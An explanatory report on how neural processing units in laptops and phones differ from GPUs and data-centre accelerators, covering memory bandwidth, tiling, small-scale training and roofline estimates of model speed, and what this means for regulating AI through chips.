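# Neural processing units in ordinary processors: how they differ from GPUs for running AI models, and what that means for hardware-based regulation

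## What NPUs are and why they raise a question for regulation

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a block of circuitry on a processor chip that runs trained neural networks using little power. Most new laptops and phones contain one. It sits beside the central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and the graphics processing unit (GPU), which draws the images on the screen. Much larger GPUs, working together by the thousand in data centres, do most of the world's heavy AI computing. Governments that want some control over AI have so far concentrated on those larger GPUs, but NPUs put hardware made for AI into machines sold in ordinary shops.

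### Training a model and running it

A neural network is in practice a long list of numbers, called weights. To run the network, a computer combines an input with these weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, Huawei, 2025) describes a language model with 135 billion weights, which would take up about 270 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and a machine with enough memory to hold them can run the model.

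Training sets the weights. The computer feeds text through the network, measures how badly the network predicted what came next, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Pangu Ultra has a vocabulary of 153,376 different tokens, and it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens of text, using 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend data-centre chips. The chips had to keep exchanging results, and under the original schedule they would have spent 30.45% of their time idle, waiting for each other's work. Better scheduling cut that to 6.8%.

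Inference uses a trained model's weights to produce output, as when a laptop summarises a PDF. It does not change the weights, so two laptops can run the same model for years without exchanging data.

For a language model, inference has two phases. In prefill, the computer processes the whole prompt at once, such as a ten-page contract and a question about it. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Engineers time the phases separately, as time to first token and time per output token, because they strain different parts of the hardware. *TeleChat to Xing4* (China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, 2026) gives an example from data-centre hardware, a simulation of a large model on 32 Ascend cards with a context of about 256,000 tokens. Having each token consult only selected parts of the earlier text raised prefill throughput 4.68 times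 but decode throughput only 1.27 times.

Quantization means storing a model's weights, or the values that pass between its layers, in fewer bits, which loses some precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Models often have to be quantized before they can run on an NPU. Developers commonly publish models in a 32-bit format, but according to Microsoft's guidance for programmers, many NPUs can do only integer arithmetic in a shorter format, such as 8 bits.

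Manufacturers advertise NPUs in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The figure is a theoretical peak. For example, an NPU with 16,000 multiplying circuits, each doing one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, has a peak of 40 TOPS at 1.25 billion ticks a second. *What TOPS Means Snapdragon X Series*, a leaflet from the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists clock frequency and number precision among the factors that determine the figure. A unit that reaches 40 TOPS on 8-bit integers may reach only half that on 16-bit numbers, so a TOPS figure means little without the number format.

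The leaflet also states that AI operations will "naturally" run faster on a device with more TOPS. That is reasonable for prefill, which is mostly arithmetic, but not for decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its main memory. The chip has to read the weights again for each token it produces. If the weights occupy 4 gigabytes and the memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the laptop cannot produce more than 25 tokens a second for one user, whatever its TOPS.

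### Three processors and one memory

On a video call, the CPU runs the calling program, the GPU draws the window, and the NPU blurs the speaker's background. CPUs and GPUs can also run AI models, as a Digital Trends buyer's guide points out, but the NPU is more efficient at sustained jobs such as background effects, speech processing and image analysis, and it keeps that load off the other two. Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* likewise says that the NPU does machine-learning arithmetic on far less power, which leaves the CPU free for multitasking and the GPU for graphics and games.

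The CPU, GPU and NPU normally share the same main memory. Apple (2020) promoted this when it introduced the M1, its first chip designed for the Mac, in which every unit works on the same data in one pool without copying it back and forth. Windows laptops with built-in graphics also share main memory among the three units, while a separate graphics card has its own. An NPU therefore adds computing power to a laptop, but it does not make the memory faster or add room for weights, so it cannot run a model that is too big for the laptop's memory.

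An NPU speeds up only those AI programs that are written to use it. On Windows, a Microsoft component called Windows ML detects the available hardware, selects the software driver expected to perform best, and falls back to the GPU or CPU if that driver fails or is missing. On Macs, the popular machine-learning library MLX uses the CPU and GPU but not Apple's NPU. A model that "runs on an AI PC" may therefore be running on the CPU or GPU, and much of what people call local AI does not use the NPU.

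Efficiency claims should be read with the same care. *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft's launch announcement for its NPU laptops, described them as up to 100 times as efficient at AI workloads. The test behind that number compared pre-release laptops with a PC containing an Nvidia 4080, a power-hungry graphics card built for games. It repeatedly ran a small language model on 512-token prompts, so it measured prefill, the phase that suits an NPU best.

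### From phones to PCs

Computer architects were using the term "neural processing unit" by 2012, but NPUs reached the public in phones in September 2017. On 2 September, Huawei (2017) presented the Kirin 970, its first phone chip with a dedicated NPU, and reported that it could recognise 2,000 images a minute. Apple announced the iPhone X ten days later. Apple's *The future is here* (2017) reports that the phone's "neural engine" performs up to 600 billion operations a second and enables Face ID, which unlocks the phone when its owner looks at it. Apple brought the neural engine to the Mac in November 2020 with the M1, at 11 trillion operations a second. PCs with x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, followed in 2023. In January, AMD (2023) announced what it called the first dedicated AI hardware in an x86 processor. On 14 December, Intel (2023) launched the Core Ultra, which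 it described as its first processor with a built-in NPU, with more than 230 PC designs planned.

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows machines whose NPU must reach at least 40 TOPS. The first models went on sale that June from $999, with Qualcomm processors rated at 45 TOPS. Microsoft's *Important terms* calls a Windows machine with a weaker NPU an "AI PC". Only machines that meet the threshold get certain Windows features, such as Recall, a searchable record of what has appeared on the screen. The threshold is a marketing and software requirement with no legal force, and it was still 40 TOPS in July 2026.

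Announced NPU speeds rose 75-fold, from 600 billion operations a second in 2017 to 45 trillion in 2024. None of the announcements gives the number format along with the figure, so part of the rise may come from counting operations on shorter numbers.

### One name for two kinds of chip

Huawei uses the term NPU both for a block in its phone chips and for its Ascend processors, which are used in data centres and compete with Nvidia's GPUs. The team that trained Pangu Ultra used 8,192 of these processors, which it called "Ascend Neural Processing Units". Ascend processors have almost nothing in common with the NPU in a laptop except the kind of arithmetic they are good at.

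China Telecom's work shows how much datacenter NPUs differ from those in laptops. Its lab pretrained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. Each card has its own high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that ordinary laptops lack. Fast links join the cards into groups that Huawei calls SuperPoDs, and other links join the groups. Training speed depends on how the work is divided across those links. On 1,024 of the chips, with very long texts, a layout that matched the traffic to the network trained about 14.5% faster than a conventional pipeline, in which each group of chips handles a few layers and passes its results on. A laptop's NPU has no such links and would have to exchange data with other machines over the laptop's Wi-Fi.

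*Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) describes a system built around Huawei's coming Ascend 960 chip. Huawei intends the system for training and running models of up to 10 trillion weights, roughly 35 times the size of China Telecom's model.

Huawei also calls its data-centre chips NPUs, and the shared name can mislead. Readers may conclude that laptops can train large models because Chinese companies do so "on NPUs", or that no NPU could matter to an export official because they know NPUs only as the part that blurs a video background. From here on, "NPU" on its own means the block inside a PC or phone processor, and "Ascend" means Huawei's data-centre chips. Ascend chips are training accelerators, which are data-centre chips with fast memory and fast links that can train large models.

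### Rules that work through chips

Hardware-based regulation is the attempt to govern AI through the making, sale, location or use of chips. A government might restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, or require a licence to export the chips themselves. It might also ask owners to report where their chips are, or make cloud companies check who is renting them. US export controls on AI chips are the best-known example, and they already affect China's chip market. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, presented the Ascend 960, due on sale in 2027, as an act of defiance against them. Hardware appeals to regulators because they can count chips and stop them at a border, which is harder to do with a model's weights because those are stored in a file.

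NPUs are awkward for regulators because a model trained in a data centre full of specialised accelerators can fit, as a file, on a business laptop with an NPU. China Telecom, for example, trained a smaller version of its large model entirely on Ascend chips and released it for anyone to download. The smaller model has 29 billion weights, which would take up about 14.5 gigabytes if quantized to 4 bits. One of the laptops in Microsoft's 2024 launch, a Lenovo ThinkPad, was available with up to 64 gigabytes of memory.

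A model that fits in memory may still run poorly, and fitting does not show that the NPU could run it. Microsoft states that NPUs run small language models while large ones need the cloud, but a few paragraphs later it anticipates NPUs letting AI agents run advanced models that would otherwise need cloud servers. How worried a regulator should be depends on how much those local models can do, and how quickly.

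If ordinary processors can run AI models, what can rules about chips still control? The answer depends partly on a rule's purpose. A rule meant to limit who can train the most capable models works only as long as training needs large numbers of closely connected specialised chips. Limiting who can use a model is a wider task, because the rule must account for every machine that can hold a copy of the weights, including those bought for spreadsheets and video calls. Hundreds of laptops together might also do what one cannot, but experiments are needed to show whether they can do so over ordinary internet connections.

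## How the chips are built

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. One grid holds a layer's weights, and the other holds the data passing through the network. Suppose a laptop is processing a 1,000-token prompt with a model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers, and a layer has 4,096 × 4,096 weights. To compute each output number, the chip multiplies a token's 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights, pair by pair, and adds up the products. The layer's output has about 4 million numbers, so the chip performs nearly 17 billion multiplications and as many additions.

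NPUs, GPUs and training accelerators all use much the same circuit, an array of multiply-accumulate units. Each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chips differ mainly in how they move numbers to the array.

### One multiplication on an NPU

Before the model runs, a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler cuts the matrices into pieces and fixes the order in which the NPU will fetch and multiply them. Intel credits much of its NPU's efficiency to this software, which keeps as much of the work as possible in memory on the chip. Intel (2026) lists only 2 megabytes of this memory for the single computing engine in the NPU of its Wildcat Lake processors. The example layer's weights take up 16.8 megabytes at 8 bits each, so the NPU has to load them a piece at a time.

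The on-chip memory is a scratchpad, which holds only what a program has explicitly copied into it. CPUs and GPUs rely more on caches, which keep recently used data automatically but need extra circuitry to track what they contain. A scratchpad doesn't need that circuitry but requires more work from the compiler, as Chips and Cheese's *Intel Meteor Lake’s NPU* (2024) explains. A scratchpad also makes timing predictable, because the chip never looks for data in a cache and fails to find it. *Qualcomm Hexagon NPU* (Mahurin, 2023) gives predictable timing as one of Qualcomm's reasons for also using a scratchpad.

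A Qualcomm programming manual (2026) describes the next steps in the Hexagon, the NPU in the company's Snapdragon processors. After copying circuits called DMA engines have brought the slices into the scratchpad, the matrix unit multiplies a 32 × 32 tile of data values by a 32 × 32 tile of weights and adds the products to a 32 × 32 block of running totals. The inputs have 16 bits each and the totals 37, which limits rounding errors. For the example layer, the unit does this multiplication and addition 128 times, covering 32 of the 4,096 numbers each time. It then rounds the totals to 16 bits, can apply a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and writes the finished tile back to the scratchpad. From there a DMA engine can copy it to main memory.

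Working in tiles saves energy because the array fetches each number once and uses it many times. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications but only 2N² input numbers. With 32 × 32 tiles, each number takes part in 32 multiplications. Mahurin called this the biggest single reason to build a dedicated matrix engine.

AMD spreads the work over a grid of small cores. Its XDNA 2 design has 32 cores in four rows of eight. Each core has 64 kilobytes of memory, and the cores also share a row of larger memories. Taka, Roesti and colleagues (2025), in *Striking the Balance*, programmed the grid to send each tile of data to all eight cores in a row at once, and each tile of weights to all four cores in a column. While a core multiplies one pair of tiles, the DMA engines load the next. The team, most of them AMD engineers, reached 38 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against a theoretical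 peak of 50 trillion. AMD's driver can also divide the grid by columns among several programs, according to Santan, an AMD engineer.

Some steps of a language model do not suit an array. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, which requires exponentials and division. NPUs run such steps on vector units, which apply one operation to a row of numbers at a time and are much weaker than the matrix unit. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports measuring 12 trillion 16-bit operations a second from the matrix unit on one Hexagon and 33 billion from a single vector thread. The chip can run only a handful of these threads at once.

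Chipmakers are trying to narrow the gap. TAP and Crews (2024) reported in *Lunar Lake AI Hardware Accelerators* that Intel had multiplied its NPU's vector throughput by 12 in one generation. In September 2026, Qualcomm (2026) announced an "Element Accelerator" for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and a much larger shared memory.

Decode processes one token at a time, which wastes most of the array because 31 of the 32 rows in a tile hold no useful data. *Tandem* (2026) describes software for the Hexagon that uses the matrix unit for prefill and switches to the vector units for ordinary decode.

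### What Apple does not disclose

Apple publishes almost nothing about the design of its Neural Engine, and it offers no public instruction set or driver interface. Programmers give a model to Apple's Core ML software, which divides the work among the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine without reporting which processor ran which part.

Most public knowledge of how these chips are built comes from reverse engineering. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) analyzed Apple's compiler, driver and firmware and measured the engine on M1 and M5 chips. The M1's engine multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers at up to about 12 trillion operations a second and keeps its running totals in a wider format. Apple advertises 16 cores for the M1's engine, but Apple's compiler divides the work among 4 cores.

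Apple rates the M4's Neural Engine at 38 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, cites measurements of about 19 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and attributes the difference to the engine converting 8-bit numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them. If so, the 8-bit format reduces memory traffic but not computing time. Reverse engineers do not fully agree on this, as Bryngelson's analysis of the M1 reports that 8-bit numbers double the rate.

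### The same multiplication on a GPU

While a program runs, a GPU's hardware determines much of what an NPU's compiler sets in advance. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU, contains 148 processors that can each keep 2,048 threads (sequences of instructions with their own data) in progress, or about 300,000 in total. For the example layer, a program gives each block of threads one tile of the output to produce, and the hardware assigns each block to a processor when one becomes free.

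A GPU's threads request data as they need it. A request to main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles, and meanwhile the processor runs other threads whose data have already arrived. Switching between threads takes almost no time because the chip keeps all their working values in fast storage. Caches shorten many of the waits, since different tiles of the output use the same weights, which are often still on the chip when they are requested again. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) calls this a "pull-oriented" way of moving data, in contrast to XDNA, where the program lays out routes in advance and pushes the data along them.

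Once the numbers arrive, the GPU handles them much as an NPU does. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had tensor cores since 2017, which are also multiply-accumulate arrays. A group of threads feeds a pair of tiles to a tensor core, which multiplies them and adds the products to running totals. The threads then write out the result. Like NPUs, Nvidia's processors have scratchpads, and the fastest matrix programs copy tiles into them explicitly, but GPU programmers can skip this step when speed matters less.

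### What each design gains and gives up

Schedulers, caches and storage for thousands of threads take up space and use power. An NPU can omit most of them because a neural network performs nearly the same steps whatever its input, so the compiler can plan those steps in advance. This can save a lot of energy when the work suits the hardware. In Bryngelson's measurements of one image-processing operation, the Neural Engine was nine times as energy-efficient as the GPU on the same chip.

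NPUs are less flexible than GPUs, which is a problem for language models because their inputs vary in length and a conversation grows with every token. A GPU program can take the length as a parameter and start more threads, but an NPU's compiler usually generates code for matrices of a fixed size. According to OpenVINO's *NPU Device*, Intel's toolkit supports variable sizes on its NPUs only as a preview, for vision models and up to a declared maximum.

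Developers get around this by compiling several versions of a model and padding each input to fit one of them. Kumaresan prepared versions for prompts of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. A 600-token prompt has to use the 1,024-token version, so about 40% of the padded input is padding. Bryngelson found that a process can keep only about 128 compiled programs loaded on the Neural Engine, which limits how many prompt lengths a developer can prepare versions for.

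NPUs also handle fewer number formats. *Lifting to tensors when compiling scientific computing workloads for AI Engines* (2026) notes that the vector units in AMD's first XDNA design have no native support for 32-bit integers or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Software has to emulate these formats, which is slow. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs handle formats from 4 to 64 bits.

An NPU can support a short number format and still give poor results. To store weights in 4 bits without losing much accuracy, developers give each small group of weights its own scale factor. Qualcomm's standard software for the Hexagon NPU allowed only one scale factor per channel, which contains many more weights. Hao and colleagues compared the two methods on a language model with 1 billion weights. The model solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems with small groups and 2.1% with Qualcomm's method. The researchers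 then wrote their own software that made small groups work on the same NPU.

To do so they had to reverse-engineer the matrix unit's instructions, which Qualcomm had not published. Qualcomm's March 2026 manual now documents them for 16-bit numbers. The Hexagon in Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite laptop chips is also no longer limited to 4 gigabytes of memory, which Chips and Cheese's *Qualcomm’s Snapdragon X2 Elite* considers the largest change in that generation. Some of the current limits of NPUs therefore come from software, documentation or a single design decision, and a manufacturer can remove them within a generation.

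### What a chip needs for training

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) began as something like a very large NPU. The first version, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit integers and a 28-megabyte scratchpad. Its main memory delivered only 34 gigabytes a second, less than a quarter of the rate in a new high-end laptop. Google used the chip only for inference.

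The second version of Google's TPU, in 2017, could train models as well as run them. It kept the large array but calculated with 16-bit floating-point numbers. Its high-bandwidth memory was about 20 times as fast as the first version's memory, and direct links joined 256 chips into one machine. Google trains its Gemini models on later TPUs. Ironwood, the version it announced in 2025, has 192 gigabytes of memory per chip and connects up to 9,216 chips.

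The important differences between a laptop's NPU and a training accelerator are therefore in memory, links, number formats and software, not in the array. Huawei's Ascend chips also combine scalar, vector and matrix units, much as Intel's, AMD's and Qualcomm's NPUs do, according to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026).

Training needs more memory than inference because the computer must keep intermediate results from every layer, along with extra values for each weight it adjusts. Training also needs links between chips because the chips sharing the work must combine their results at every step.

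A chip's number formats affect how accurately it can compute gradients, the values that indicate how far and in which direction to move each weight during training. Many gradients are tiny and can round to zero in the standard 16-bit floating-point format. TPUs and recent GPUs support bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number but fewer digits. Formats that are good enough for inference can make gradients inaccurate. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for a 4-billion-weight model with its weights in several formats and compared them with a 32-bit reference. The error was 9% with 16-bit weights, 19% with 8-bit weights and 98% with 4-bit weights.

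Training requires calculations that run backward through the network as well as forward, but the software supplied with NPUs generally runs only the forward ones. Software for other processors can have a similar gap. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training on an iPhone 17 Pro with MLX, Apple's library for the CPU and GPU. MLX used the phone's fast matrix units for the forward calculation but not for the backward one. Fixing this made each training step about 1.55 times as fast on average.

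The table compares two units on one laptop processor, Intel's Panther Lake, with two of Nvidia's separate GPUs.

| | Laptop NPU (Panther Lake) | Integrated GPU (Panther Lake) | Gaming GPU (RTX 5090) | Data-centre GPU (B200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 8-bit integers | 50 TOPS | 120 TOPS | 838 TOPS | about 4,500 TOPS |
| Memory | up to 96 GB, shared | same memory | 32 GB of its own | 180 GB of its own |
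| Memory bandwidth | about 150 GB/s, shared | same | 1,792 GB/s | about 8,000 GB/s |
| Link to other chips, both directions added | none of its own | none of its own | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 1,800 GB/s (NVLink) |
| Power | part of the processor's 25 W base rating | part of the same 25 W | 575 W | 1,000 W |

The Nvidia columns come from the company's own specifications. For Panther Lake, the peak rates come from a datasheet by the reseller SCC (2026), the memory speed from Wccftech, and the memory size from congatec's *Intel Core Ultra Series 3*, a catalogue of industrial modules. SCC doesn't state the number format for its peak rates, but Intel quoted its previous generation's figures for 8-bit integers. Qualcomm (2025) advertises a faster laptop NPU than Panther Lake's, rated at 80 TOPS, in the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme.

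Advertised rates for GPUs need the same caution as those for NPUs. Nvidia markets the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS", four times the figure in the table. Nvidia's figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero.

A laptop can hold a larger model than the gaming card can, but it reads the weights at about a twelfth of the speed. The integrated GPU also has more than twice the peak rate of the NPU on the same chip, so the NPU's advantage is that it uses less power. Much of that advantage comes from its small size. At peak, a 50-TOPS NPU drawing 10 watts would perform 5 trillion operations per second per watt, only slightly more than the roughly 4.5 trillion of a B200 at its rated power.

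### Training on consumer NPUs

Several people have trained networks on consumer NPUs, all at a small scale. The Neural Engine has no operation for the backward calculation, but Bryngelson built one from the engine's forward operations. The whole training loop, including the weight updates, then ran on the engine. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 90.8% accuracy after 300 steps on an M1, but it trained no faster than it would have on the CPU or GPU.

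Kumaresan used an M4 Max to train a language model with 110 million weights on simple stories. Training for 1,000 steps took 22 minutes. The Neural Engine did the forward calculation and part of the backward one, while the CPU calculated the gradients for the weights and updated them.

The main obstacle to training was that Apple's compiler builds the weights into the program, and training changes them at every step. Recompiling took 4.2 seconds a step. Kumaresan cut this to half a second by replacing the weight files of already compiled programs. Even so, training ran at 0.66 trillion operations a second, about 3.5% of the engine's measured peak. Kumaresan did not test the finished model on any task.

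Taka and colleagues cite an earlier project that used AMD's hardware to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually for a particular purpose. Moving the matrix multiplications to the NPU made the fine-tuning 2.8 times as fast as it was on the CPU alone.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the largest models, with 2 to 4 billion weights, on two OnePlus phones with Snapdragon chips. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. If W is a frozen matrix and X the data coming in, the layer's output is

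Y = XWᵀ + s(XAᵀ)Bᵀ

where A and B are the thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. In a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, W has 16.8 million numbers. With the 16-row matrices that Zheng's team used, A and B have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many.

Each training step still multiplies by the frozen weights W three times: once in the forward pass, once when the phone recalculates results it had no room to keep, and once in the backward pass. The team ran all three multiplications on the NPU and the rest of the work on the CPU. Qualcomm's hardware could do the backward multiplication, but the inference software offered no way to request it, so the team wrote new routines that used the weights already in memory.

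Training a 4-billion-weight model on 1.48 million tokens, roughly the length of a dozen novels, took 7.8 hours at about 53 tokens a second. Both phones needed an external cooler to maintain full speed. Without one, the newer phone had to pause repeatedly and averaged 27 tokens a second. Models fine-tuned on the phones scored within about one percentage point of those trained on an RTX 5090 on a test of tagging films.

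A training step ran about four times as fast on the NPU as on the CPU with well-optimised code. The NPU was also 13 to 19 times as fast as the phones' GPUs on a 3-billion-weight model, but that difference is partly due to software. The GPUs ran a different program, which padded its inputs and crashed on all four attempts on the older phone.

A phone's NPU can therefore adapt a small model to its owner overnight, but it is nowhere near able to pretrain a large one. At 53 tokens a second, one phone would need about 8,000 years to process the 13.2 trillion tokens that Huawei used for Pangu Ultra, and that speed is for a model about a thirty-fourth the size of Pangu Ultra with nearly all its weights frozen. The largest language model that anyone has reported training from scratch on a consumer NPU appears to have 110 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Pangu Ultra.

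### Matrix units inside the CPU

CPU designers are now adding matrix arrays to CPUs as well. Intel has included Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) in its Xeon server processors since 2023. Arm, whose designs are the basis of most phone processors, has the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), and MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 phone chip already includes the second version. Android Authority's *Your next CPU could be the biggest AI upgrade in years* (2026) reports that AMD and Intel have jointly announced AI Compute Extensions (ACE) for future x86 processors.

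Matrix units in CPUs do the same kind of arithmetic as an NPU, but programs use them through ordinary processor instructions. An NPU needs its own driver and compiler, which vary by manufacturer. In Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite, each cluster of CPU cores shares one matrix engine, and SemiAccurate's *A Deep Dive Into The Qualcomm X2 Elite CPU and GPU* (2025) notes that the cores do not treat it as an external device. Android Authority expects this to attract developers who have avoided NPUs because of their proprietary software.

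NPUs are still faster than CPUs at matrix multiplication, though the gap can narrow quickly. Zheng and colleagues timed the same 16-bit matrix multiplication on both in their two phones. On the older phone, the NPU ran 26 times as fast as the CPU's matrix instructions. On the newer phone, one chip generation later, it ran about 7 times as fast, almost entirely because the CPU had improved.

The label "NPU" is becoming a poor guide to which machines have hardware for AI. Panther Lake has matrix units in both its NPU and its integrated GPU, and a later PC processor with ACE would have them in its CPU too. A manufacturer could leave the NPU out of such a processor and still sell a chip with matrix units built for neural networks.

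## What calculation predicts for running and training a model

We can estimate how fast a chip could run a language model from the chip's peak arithmetic rate, its memory bandwidth and the size of the model. We can estimate what training the model would take in a similar way. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the differences between what running and training require are far larger.

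The example model has 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, so it takes up 4 gigabytes. It has the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that Meta released in 2024. The laptop's memory delivers 136 gigabytes a second, slightly less than Panther Lake's, and its NPU peaks at 50 TOPS on 8-bit integers.

### The roofline model

The standard method comes from Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, who devised it for CPUs with several cores. A chip has to fetch numbers from main memory and calculate with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

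speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

Operational intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. On a graph of maximum speed against operational intensity, the line slopes upward and then runs flat. Programs under the slope are memory-bound, and programs under the flat part are compute-bound. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where the intensity equals the peak rate divided by the memory bandwidth. For the example laptop, that is 50 trillion operations per second divided by 136 billion bytes per second, or about 368 operations per byte. A program with a lower intensity leaves part of the NPU idle.

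Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program that performed one operation per byte ran no faster on it. Likewise, a laptop maker that doubles an NPU's TOPS but keeps the same memory will not speed up any memory-bound program.

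### Decode for one user

To produce one token, the NPU multiplies by each weight once and adds the product to a total, which makes two operations per weight. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this count, and for the example model it comes to 16 billion operations per token. Each weight takes up half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte, far below 368. Decode is therefore memory-bound, and its limit is simple:

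tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token = 136 ÷ 4 = 34

If arithmetic were the only limit, the NPU could generate 50 trillion ÷ 16 billion, or about 3,100, tokens a second. It uses about 1% of its arithmetic capacity during decode. The laptop's integrated GPU shares the same memory, so it would be limited to the same decode speed.

Quantization raises the limit by shrinking the weights. At 16 bits, the laptop could produce at most 8.5 tokens a second. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the intensity of decode at one to two operations per byte, which corresponds to 16-bit and 8-bit weights respectively.

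The formula counts only the weights, but the chip also reads the key-value cache (KV cache), which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model does not have to recompute them. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026), which applies the roofline model to personal devices, counts both as memory traffic. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-weight version has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For each token, every head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so at 16 bits per number the cache grows by about 131 kilobytes per token. After 8,192 tokens, the cache takes up 1.07 gigabytes, which lowers the limit from 34 tokens a second to 27. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, the cache is over four times as large as the quantized weights, and the limit is about 6 tokens a second.

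Two smaller errors partly cancel out. Quantized models need scale factors, and a 16-bit factor for every 32 weights would enlarge the file to 4.5 gigabytes and lower the limit to 30. The model's input table raises the limit, because the chip looks up only one row at a time. The table has a row of 4,096 weights for each of the model's 128,000 possible tokens, or about 500 million weights.

A chip can also get more than one token from each reading of the weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave its V3 model a small module that predicts the token after next. The main model checks the prediction while it processes the next token, which takes extra arithmetic but not another reading of the weights. Most predictions were right, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a speed-up of 1.8 times. The same gain would raise the laptop's limit to about 61 tokens a second.

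The remaining assumption is that the memory delivers its full advertised bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested this on four Nvidia data-centre GPUs, each serving one user with 16-bit weights. With about 2,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B ran at 78% of the calculated limit on an L4, which has an advertised bandwidth of 300 gigabytes a second, but at only 30% on an H100, which has 3,350.

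Chen suspected that the H100 finished its many small tasks so quickly that it kept waiting for the CPU to launch the next one. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of tasks for a similar model and replayed it without the CPU launching each one. This made decode 26% faster on the H100 but only 3% faster on the L4. Even then, the H100 remained well short of its limit, so waiting for the CPU explains only part of the gap. A laptop's memory is closer in speed to the L4's, which suggests that the formula should be a fair guide for laptops if the software is as good.

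Cutting a model from 16 bits to 4 should make decode nearly four times as fast, but Chen found that the speedup on the L4 depended on the software. The time per token fell from 62 milliseconds to 59 with one package, 45 with another and 17 with a third.

### Why prefill is different

During prefill, the NPU applies each weight it reads to many tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, reading the weights once takes 29 milliseconds, while the 16 trillion operations take 320 milliseconds. Compute speed therefore limits prefill here, and a faster NPU would shorten it.

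The two times are equal at about 92 tokens. Memory limits the speed below that number, and arithmetic limits it above. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), points out that it makes no difference whether the tokens come from one text or several.

If the user asks for a 300-token answer to the 1,000-token prompt, prefill takes about a third of a second and decode takes nearly nine seconds. Doubling the NPU's TOPS would save 0.16 seconds, while doubling the memory bandwidth would save more than four. Prefill takes longer than decode when the user asks for a one-sentence summary of a 20,000-token report. It then takes 6.4 seconds for the weights alone, while decoding a 30-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds.

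Counting two operations per weight leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, provides a formula for adding this step. Attention adds less than 2% to the arithmetic for the 1,000-token prompt. It adds about a third for the 20,000-token report, so its prefill takes roughly 8.5 seconds.

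Chips also fall short of their peak arithmetic rates. According to How To Scale Your Model, Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach 80–85% of their advertised rates on matrix multiplication alone. Softmax and similar steps take additional time.

### The same model on a data-centre GPU

Nvidia lists its current data-centre GPU, Rubin, as having 288 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second, and a speed of 17.5 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit floating-point numbers. The table applies the same formulas to both chips and ignores the KV cache.

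| | Laptop NPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 136 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s |
| Peak rate, 8-bit numbers | 50 trillion/s | 17,500 trillion/s |
| Decode limit from bandwidth, one user | 34 tokens/s | 4,800 tokens/s |
| Decode limit from arithmetic | about 3,100 tokens/s | about 1.1 million tokens/s |
| Tokens per reading at which the limits meet | 92 | 228 |

With one user, the GPU would leave over 99.5% of its arithmetic capacity unused, an even larger share than the NPU would. It would probably also fall short of 4,800 tokens a second, given what Chen found on the H100.

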